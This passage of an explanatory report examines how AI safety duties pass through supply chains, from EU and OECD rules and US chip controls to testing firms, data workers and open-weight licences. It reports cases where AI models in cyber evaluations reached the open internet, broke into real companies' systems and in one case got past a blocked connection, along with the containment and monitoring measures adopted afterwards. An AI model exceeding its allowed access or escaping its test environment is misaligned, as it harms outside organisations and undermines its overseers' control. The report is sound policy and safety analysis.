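The calculation also treats a duty as either present or absent, though a firm can pass on a weaker version. OpenAI lets the next tier adopt its Code "or equivalent standards", and after three firms have each decided what is equivalent, little of the original Code may remain. Hospitals that receive the duty may also fail to carry it out. If 80% of them comply, the duty is carried out at the end of only 41% of the original chains.

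### What law and official guidance add

A law can place a duty directly on each firm, so that it applies even if a contract leaves it out. The EU's AI Act does this in part. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that intend to build it into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, how it works with other software, and its acceptable use policy. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act makes many labs pass their usage policies one step down the supply chain, but it doesn't make them check whether anyone follows them.

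Under Article 25, a builder that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the legal duties of that tool's provider, because it has changed the system's purpose to one that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the firms that supply its components, tools or services, specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A supplier that releases a component to the public under an open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

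Article 25 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission's proposed postponement, discussed in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026), would move this to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Supply contracts often last several years, so firms should include the Article 25 terms in new ones whichever date applies to them.

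The Act leaves most details of these agreements to the parties. Yoo argues that technical standards help because they clarify which firm in the chain handles which function. For the hiring tool, a standard could make the lab responsible for reporting the model's known biases, the builder for testing the finished tool on realistic applications, and the employer for tracking whom it rejects.

Official guidance can also address firms that no statute covers. Two committees of the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on January 26, 2026. The OECD published it on February 19, according to the law firm Freshfields, and released it at that month's AI summit in India. The voluntary guidance helps companies apply the OECD's existing standards on business conduct and AI when they develop or use AI systems. AusNCP, the Australian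 government's contact point for those standards, reported in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that an online tool for comparing the guidance with national frameworks would follow in mid-2026.

The OECD's standards on business conduct base a company's responsibility on its connection to a harm. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help put it right. One that is linked to the harm only through a business partner should use whatever leverage it has over that partner, and try to gain more if it has too little. A lab could not excuse itself by saying that its contract is with the builder and not the hospital. But nobody can fine a company for ignoring the guidance. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, also complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final text fails to identify many of AI's risks to people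 and the environment, though it still considers the guidance useful because it applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI.

### Does this reduce the risk or only shift the blame?

A lab can use all these instruments to protect itself without making anyone safer. It can have a smaller firm sign a rule, then point to the signature in its own defence after an accident. Parts of the labs' terms support this objection. Anthropic's contractors must cover its losses from outside claims that arise from their negligence or a security breach. Their liability for security breaches has no limit, but a firm of 20 people can't pay for a catastrophe, whatever its contract says. Third parties get no rights under the agreement, so a victim can't enforce it. OpenAI's Code forbids suppliers to set an excessive pace of work, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to prices or deadlines that would allow a slower one.

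The AI Act has a similar weakness. When a builder turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to cooperate and hand over the information the builder needs, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make such a change. A lab can therefore reduce its obligations by banning a use it expects some customers to attempt anyway.

But some duties belong further down the chain, because the partner alone can control the risk. Only the testing firm can configure its own firewall, and a hospital is better placed than a lab to make doctors read a letter before they send it. Making these firms liable gives them a reason to take care. And a contract that makes a supplier cover a lab's losses doesn't normally stop a victim from suing the lab.

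The objection is therefore right about only some clauses. A duty is likely to reduce risk if the firm that receives it has the information, money and authority to carry it out. The OECD's general 2018 guidance on due diligence says that each company keeps its own responsibility when an expectation is passed on. An initiative's norms could say that a lab that passes on a duty must also supply the means to carry it out and remain answerable for the result. For the isolation rule, the lab would pay for the tester's separate network, check it before the first test, and itself report any escape to the initiative.

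## Chip makers and cloud companies

A cloud company knows which of its customers rent ten thousand chips at once, and it can switch those chips off. It could act as a checkpoint for the whole industry, even if no lab has the leverage to make it do so. Heim and colleagues set out this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposing that compute providers secure the AI systems on their machines, keep records, verify what large customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

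### Which duties bind compute providers

Several AI safety norms depend on compute providers but don't bind them. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes the developer responsible for hardware security even when it rents the hardware. The cloud company controls the building, the technicians and much of the software, but its duties to the developer come mostly from their contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft promised the White House in 2023 to protect model weights, but they did so as model developers.

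The reporting of very large training runs works in much the same way. Under the AI Act, the developer, not the chip supplier, must notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later and the proposal never took effect.

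In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which restricted the export of chips and of the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the withdrawal ended both the control on weights and a scheme for approving data-centre operators in advance. US export rules now cover chip rental more closely than before, and cover the weights stored on those chips less closely.

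Customer checks first became binding for companies in China that buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. Since January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) has required these companies to screen their own customers and prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

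### The US rule of November 19, 2026

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could still rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, as Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports. BIS published a rule against this remote access on November 19, effective the same day.

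An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The same applies if the computing goes to companies from Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. Being aware of a high probability that the data centre does this, or will do it, also counts as knowing.

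The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 units, so 758 of them cross the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier lab, since 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

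The rule also passes duties down the supply chain, as a flow-down clause does. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a company that ships chips without a licence must notify the recipient that the recipient will need BIS's approval if it later uses them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The seller must also obtain the data centre's records of its own customer checks. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption gives the seller a much stronger reason to insist on answers than an ordinary procurement questionnaire does. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

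As a safety norm, the rule has large gaps. It concerns who owns the customer, so a data centre may rent 100,000 chips to a reckless American start-up without asking what the start-up is training. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still lease data centres there, although analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* think the big American cloud companies are unlikely to take the risk.

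Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority to control such rentals, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now holds that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing.

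### A customer check, step by step

Suppose a start-up registered in Dubai asks a Malaysian data centre for 800 H100s for four months. A "know your customer" check under the new rule might go like this:

1. The data centre establishes who the customer is, from its company registration, its directors' identity documents and the bank account that will pay.
2. It traces the owners up to the ultimate parent. The start-up belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a firm with its headquarters in Shenzhen, so the start-up counts as Chinese.
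3. It compares all these names with government blacklists, such as the US Entity List.
4. It asks what the chips are for and whether anyone else will use them or receive the resulting model.
5. It adds up the computing that all its Chinese customers would have. The start-up's 800 chips alone come to 12.7 million units, which is over the threshold.
6. It refuses the order, offers fewer chips or applies for a licence. It keeps the records for its chip supplier, and repeats the check if the customer's ownership or use changes.

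Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the burden to be modest. He told the Hindustan Times, in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that companies should already have some idea who their customers are. This is probably true of customers who deal directly and answer honestly. The second and fourth steps are much harder when a customer lies, because some countries keep ownership secret and the data centre can't easily find out who else will use the chips.

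### What a cloud company can see without reading the data

A cloud company can check some of a customer's answers against information it needs anyway for billing and maintenance. It knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and can usually measure how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Heim and colleagues discuss using such information to classify the workload and account for the computing.

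Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy data traffic among them. When a finished model serves the public, demand rises and falls with the time of day, and small groups of chips can answer requests separately. A cloud company can often use these differences to tell training from serving without seeing any text or code.

A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved. For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, the total would be 7.7 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or 3.1 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40%. The estimate can be useful to a regulator even if the company doesn't know the exact share, since the run would pass 10^25 operations even at 15%.

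These figures do not show what the model learned or what it can do. Removing the safeguards from an existing open-weight model may take so little computing that nothing looks unusual. If a customer rents an entire building and installs its own software, the provider may be able to measure little more than electricity use and the volume of network traffic entering and leaving the building.

### Splitting the work and using resellers

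A Chinese lab could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. Each operator would supply 11.1 million units, just under the threshold, but the lab would have 3,500 chips in total. The US rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres that share a workload, so one training run spread over all five should count towards the threshold as a whole. But each operator sees only its own part and may not know about the others. Slow connections make it difficult to train one large model this way, though the lab could easily run separate experiments at each site. Only a body that received records from all five operators could calculate the total.

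A reseller might rent 2,000 chips from a data centre and rent them on to a lab that the data centre would have refused. The data centre may see only the reseller, which looks like a respectable customer. The rule covers this too, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it extends to customers who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. Again, this depends on what the data centre knows. It can demand the reseller's customer list, but a dishonest reseller will supply a false one.

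Usage patterns can help a data centre operator check what a reseller says about its clients. A reseller with 40 small clients should produce 40 irregular patterns of use. If all its chips run in sync for two months, it probably has one large client, and the operator should ask who that is.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

A chip maker is one step further from the user than a data centre is, and has to rely on what the data centre's operator tells it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment for data centres in South-East Asia. Its customers reportedly included Alibaba. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that serving Chinese customers was not inherently illegal, but that US authorities suspected Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips themselves to China.

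Nvidia said in 2025 that there was no evidence of this, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities had found no violations. An inspection can establish that chips were in a building on a particular day, but counting them does not show who is renting them. People familiar with a BIS official's visit to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 told the Times that some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and that US officials worried Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere afterwards. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive proof.

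MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments gave their own account. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents and the Singaporean authorities inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

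The New York Times alleges that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and adds that the chips may have come from Nvidia or through third parties. If the allegation is true, the "no sell" list did not stop the supply. The list may have left out the subsidiary, other firms may have supplied the chips, or the permission may have overridden the list.

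Members of Congress have also questioned Nvidia's assurances about other customers. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* describes details of licence applications that lawmakers on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19. They show that Nvidia applied in April 2026 to sell more than 40,000 H200 chips to a company with ties to Megaspeed. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and its competitor AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. Identical ratings don't help a regulator decide which customers to inspect. Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of two other companies in the release and found them empty. Nvidia says that all its shipments were legal and that the government authorised them.

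The regulator, the Commerce Department, has also drawn criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but "Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. The government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

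As of early December, the criminal investigation and the blacklisting are confirmed, but nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that Nvidia knew of any diversion. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* reports that both companies deny wrongdoing, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. An initiative that receives a similar assurance from a supplier should ask which subsidiaries and resellers it covers, whether the inspector matched serial numbers to sales records, and whether the customer knew the date of the visit in advance.

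### Why the duties came from states

A data centre operator that turns away a suspicious customer loses the sale, and the customer can go to a competitor. A voluntary body could in theory get all its members to refuse together, but rivals who agree to refuse a class of customers risk an antitrust lawsuit. A government order largely removes that risk and also binds companies that would never have joined the body.

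States can also impose much heavier penalties than voluntary bodies can. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, twice the value of the goods, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). A voluntary body can expel a member, but an expelled data centre would keep its chips and customers.

However, the US government acted mainly to keep computing power from China. Fedasiuk said that the Commerce Department had considered controlling remote computing as early as the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. He thinks the controversy over Nvidia greatly affected the government's willingness to act. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that BIS issued. Because the duty arose this way, it may not last if relations with China improve.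 The same administration had made it easier in January 2026 to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.

Many foreign data centres now have to collect ownership records for their chip suppliers. A voluntary initiative could ask its members to run the same check on every customer that rents enough chips to train a frontier model, whatever its nationality, and to ask whether that customer has published a safety framework. This would cost members far less than turning customers away, and the answers would show which developers had made no safety commitments.

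### The double role of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be the most valuable members of such an initiative, but each invests in, supplies and competes with a lab it would be checking. For Amazon and Google that lab is Anthropic, and for Microsoft it is OpenAI.

If Amazon suspended Anthropic's computing over a broken safety norm, it would lose revenue and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic, but it would also hold back a competitor. Outsiders could therefore suspect Amazon of protecting its investment if it was lenient, or of attacking a rival if it was severe. Amazon would be in a better position if the initiative had set the grounds for suspension in advance and an independent party decided whether they applied.

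Training records create a similar problem, because the estimate of operations described above would let Google work out roughly how large a model Anthropic was training on Google's chips. An initiative could have Google's cloud business send such figures straight to an independent office and bar the staff who develop Gemini from seeing them.

All three companies also help write AI norms through the Frontier Model Forum, and Google will do so through the planned Standards Authority too. Their representatives can vote on how labs should protect model weights while knowing what each option would cost their own data centres. Labs that only rent computing have the opposite interest, since they want their suppliers to pay for the security. Members should at least declare which of their businesses a proposed norm would affect, and report compliance separately for each.

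Regulation can also favour these companies. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The separate limit on serving Chinese companies has no such exception, according to WilmerHale, and could affect American firms. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

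Customer checks also stop working when the provider and the customer are the same company. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company can estimate the size of the run or switch it off. Meta and xAI also train models in their own data centres. An initiative that relied on cloud companies to check their customers would monitor Anthropic far more closely than Google, unless Google gave an outside auditor the same figures about itself.

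## Suppliers of data, testing and software

A lab has much more bargaining power over a small testing firm or a labelling contractor than over Amazon. But that power helps only if the lab settles who is responsible for each safeguard and checks that the safeguard works. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all learned that one testing firm's environment had let their models reach the open internet and break into real organisations' systems.

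### Testing

Before releasing a model, labs turn off some of its safeguards and test how well it can hack. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security firm Irregular built exercises like this for several leading labs.

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in its September 9 assessment. Irregular had built all of the exercises, and Anthropic ran them in its regular pre-release testing. The prompts set no limits on which systems the models could attack and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One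 fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the models attacked the real company.

Containment depended on both firms, because Irregular had built the environment and Anthropic had written the prompt and kept the transcripts. Anthropic said that neither firm had known about the open connection, which it blamed on a "misunderstanding" between them. Either firm could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs or read more of the transcripts afterwards. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those involving third parties.

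None of the four labs appears to have published its contract with Irregular, so outsiders can't tell which firm had promised to seal the environment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Sabin describes the evaluations as typically having internet access, but OpenAI (2026) says Irregular's tests of its models were meant to be isolated. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. The cause may have been a technician's slip, or a normal feature of Irregular's tests that the labs had not understood. A check before each run would catch a slip, but to prevent a misunderstanding, the lab and Irregular would need to agree on a written description of the environment. Irregular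 plans to introduce a clearer process for this.

The labs' deadlines may have contributed. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It had checked whether the fictional company's name belonged to a real one, but missed an obscure website.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, which it disabled. That scenario explains the attacks on the company with the matching name, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. All three involved the open connection, so a customer should ask whether Irregular has checked every environment it runs.

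The table compares these cases with two in which Irregular played no part.

| Lab whose model was involved | Who was responsible for the environment | Internet access | How the lab found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular built it, Anthropic ran the tests | Open by mistake | Its own searches in July and August | July 30 and September 9 |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
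| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told it in late July | August 5 |
| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | The Institute told OpenAI on August 3 | August 4 |
| OpenAI (the Hugging Face break-in) | OpenAI | Blocked, but the models got through | Its own investigation | July 21 |

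The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found its problem much faster than Anthropic, which took about seven months to find its January incident. According to OpenAI, the Institute started the evaluation on July 25, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and it contained the activity within about an hour. The Institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them how they could use it. Anthropic began searching only on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and told Irregular four days later.

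Labs can't solve this problem just by doing all their own testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The labs also differed in how openly they reported the incidents. Meta confirmed its case on August 5 and attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two days later, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026), although it had already told Google. Google's models had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google said so publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities,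 but considered public disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. Until Google disclosed the incident publicly, Irregular's other customers could not have learned from it that the same fault had affected a fourth lab.

### What changed in testing

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It has since asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that Anthropic says it also follows. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and this setup must be verified before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that the exercise can be solved, since models tend to look elsewhere when it can't. Prompts should state the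 boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts that may turn out to be false. A monitor should alert a human and end any run that goes out of bounds.

These practices are specific enough for an inspector to check. But they do not specify who verifies the setup, and a similar gap caused the incidents. The published version also sets no deadline for reporting an escape or period for keeping logs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* identifies another gap. Customers need to be able to find out months later whether their own tests used a configuration that turned out to be faulty, and a contract that covers only a test's targets and dates may not give them that right.

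OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and notification. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work by October 1.

Governments have also issued guidance. On October 16, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It recommends restricting network access to an approved list where possible and sending the traffic through a monitored gateway. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's controls,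 whether or not it affects an outsider. This is broader than the definition in OpenAI's supplier contracts, which depends on harm to OpenAI's data. Under the agencies' definition, Google's case could count as an incident even if the model did no damage. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards and tells testers to practise emergency shutdowns.

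Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic was separate from this investigation and concerned the use of AI in research. METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents by early December, so the public accounts of who failed to close the connection still came from the firms involved.

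### Data work

Norms for data work mainly protect the people who label data and grade models' answers. The Partnership on AI calls this work data enrichment. Its 2021 white paper, *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, argued that an AI developer's decisions about tasks, prices and deadlines strongly affect these workers' conditions. In its 2022 guidelines, the Partnership asked developers to pay workers above the local living wage, run a pilot before each project, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions, and set up a regular way to communicate with them.

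Many workers are paid by the task, so a pilot helps set fair pay by showing how long tasks take. At 50 cents a task, a worker who needs two minutes per task earns $15 an hour, but one who needs five minutes earns only $6. A developer that underestimates the time could break its promise of a living wage without noticing.

Google DeepMind adopted the guidelines, and the Partnership published a case study of how it did so. DeepMind appears to be the only leading lab whose adoption is documented in this detail. The guidelines affect a labelling firm only if the lab's staff apply them to each project and put the necessary terms into the contract.

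In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate the answers of Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Workers hired through subcontractors earned less than GlobalLogic's direct employees for the same work. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against its code of conduct. The Partnership's guidelines, which Google's AI lab had adopted, place part of that responsibility on the company that commissions the work.

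Fairwork, a research project based partly at the University of Oxford, rates digital labour platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. It gathers evidence from workers as well as companies, so it depends less on what companies publish than most assessments of AI labs do. In 2023, it gave one point to Remotasks, the platform through which Scale AI hired many of its labellers. A low score may partly reflect missing evidence, and conditions may have changed since. Scale AI signed the eight White House commitments that year, but none of them dealt with data workers' pay.

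### Software and services

Labs have promised to protect their models and systems from intruders. They pass this duty to software vendors mainly through security terms in contracts, but a vendor that sells the same sales or personnel software to thousands of businesses may not change its product for one lab.

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems through weaknesses in vendors' software, as part of a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers had tried for several days to break in directly before its AI agents found this route in under 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

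Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said no source code or model weights were exposed, and it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

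Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with software vendors, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Even Anthropic's account suggests that its vendors were an easier way in than its own software.

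Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws. A customer can switch off a service this way without negotiating a new contract, if it can manage without the software for a while. But Anthropic still relied at least partly on the vendors' word when it decided to restore the services.

Six months earlier, outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat used the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and that they got access partly because one of them was a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

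*A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a blog post by the security company PointGuard AI, instead describes compromised contractor credentials. It adds that the group worked out where to find the model using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. The post is weaker evidence than Anthropic's statement. If the post is right, a leak at a data supplier helped outsiders access a model through a different vendor, and a lab that reviewed each supplier separately could easily miss the connection.

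### Shared weaknesses

In most of these cases, the lab relied on a safeguard that another firm ran, and nobody inspected it until something went wrong. Anthropic searched its test transcripts because OpenAI had reported an accident, and it learned from Cathedral about the flaws in its business software. Subcontracting at GlobalLogic also made responsibility unclear, since Google could say the employer was responsible and the employer could say the same of the firm below it.

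An initiative could require a lab and its supplier to sign a short record before work starts, naming one person to operate each safeguard and another to check it. For a hacking test, an engineer at the testing firm might disconnect the test environment from the internet, and an engineer at the lab might then try to reach an outside website from inside it. This would take minutes. A similar record for data work could name the person at the lab who compares workers' actual hourly earnings with the living wage.

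These incidents do not establish how often suppliers fail. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. Irregular puts its figure at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which could still mean several break-ins in 100,000 runs. The two figures measure different things, and both come from a search for accidents at or around one supplier.

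The four labs' cases with Irregular involved the same firm and the same kind of open connection, so they are also not four independent failures. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. To estimate how often agents escape, an initiative would need the number of runs and escapes from every testing firm its members use, including firms that report no escapes.

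## Firms that build on a lab's model

A lab can reject a supplier's work, but it often can't see what customers do with its model, especially after they download the weights. Even so, researchers have best measured the loss of norms in open-weight models, because developers publish much of what they build on these models.

### Licences on open-weight models

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models, had behavioural-use clauses, which ban uses such as surveillance, disinformation or writing malware. Most of the others, such as IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen, had ordinary open-source licences that allow any use.

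Like BLOOM's, these bans are usually meant to apply to every modified version of the model. A company that builds an application on the model must also include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence, as Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. If the company leaves them out and publishes the application under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, a police department that installs the application would have no way of knowing that the model's licence forbids surveillance.

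Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how often licence terms carry over from a training dataset to a model and then to an application, across 232,270 such chains. The datasets and models came from Hugging Face, where developers can list the data they used to train a model. The researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for applications that name one of these models, then analysed the structure of the code to find those that actually call it. They used a scanning tool to identify each application's licence.

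The search produced 294,012 candidate chains. The researchers dropped about 30,000 because no application used the model directly, and another 32,000 because they couldn't classify one of the licences in the chain. The remaining chains contained 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. The researchers then sorted the licences into seven categories by the obligations they impose. Behavioural-use licences, such as Llama's, fall into a category for machine-learning licences.

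In 62.3% of the chains from dataset to model to application, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The rates below come from the other 87,639 chains. Machine-learning licences were kept in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. In 77.9% of these later steps, the application had a permissive licence instead. Permissive licences, which require little more than crediting the author, were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Every category with stronger obligations was kept from dataset to application in less than 7% of cases.

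The licence for StarCoder, a widely used code-writing model, restricts how the model may be used. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognisable licence, 314 dropped its terms. The 80% rate assumed in the earlier calculation of how often a duty survives a handover is therefore far too optimistic for this step.

Jewitt and colleagues think that developers who can't satisfy a licence's terms often choose a permissive licence or declare none. Tools for checking licences probably matter too. Copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on a work to share the result under the same terms, were kept at 39.0% of the steps from model to application. Programmers have known these licences for decades and have software that checks for them, but nothing comparable exists for behavioural-use clauses.

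The comparison may somewhat understate compliance with behavioural-use licences. A copyleft licence has to cover the application itself, but a developer can comply with behavioural-use terms by enclosing a copy of them, which a comparison of labels could miss. The 4.2% figure also counts an application once for every dataset behind its model, so models with many datasets have more influence on it. The figure for StarCoder, 7 of 321 applications or about 2%, avoids this repeated counting and is even lower.

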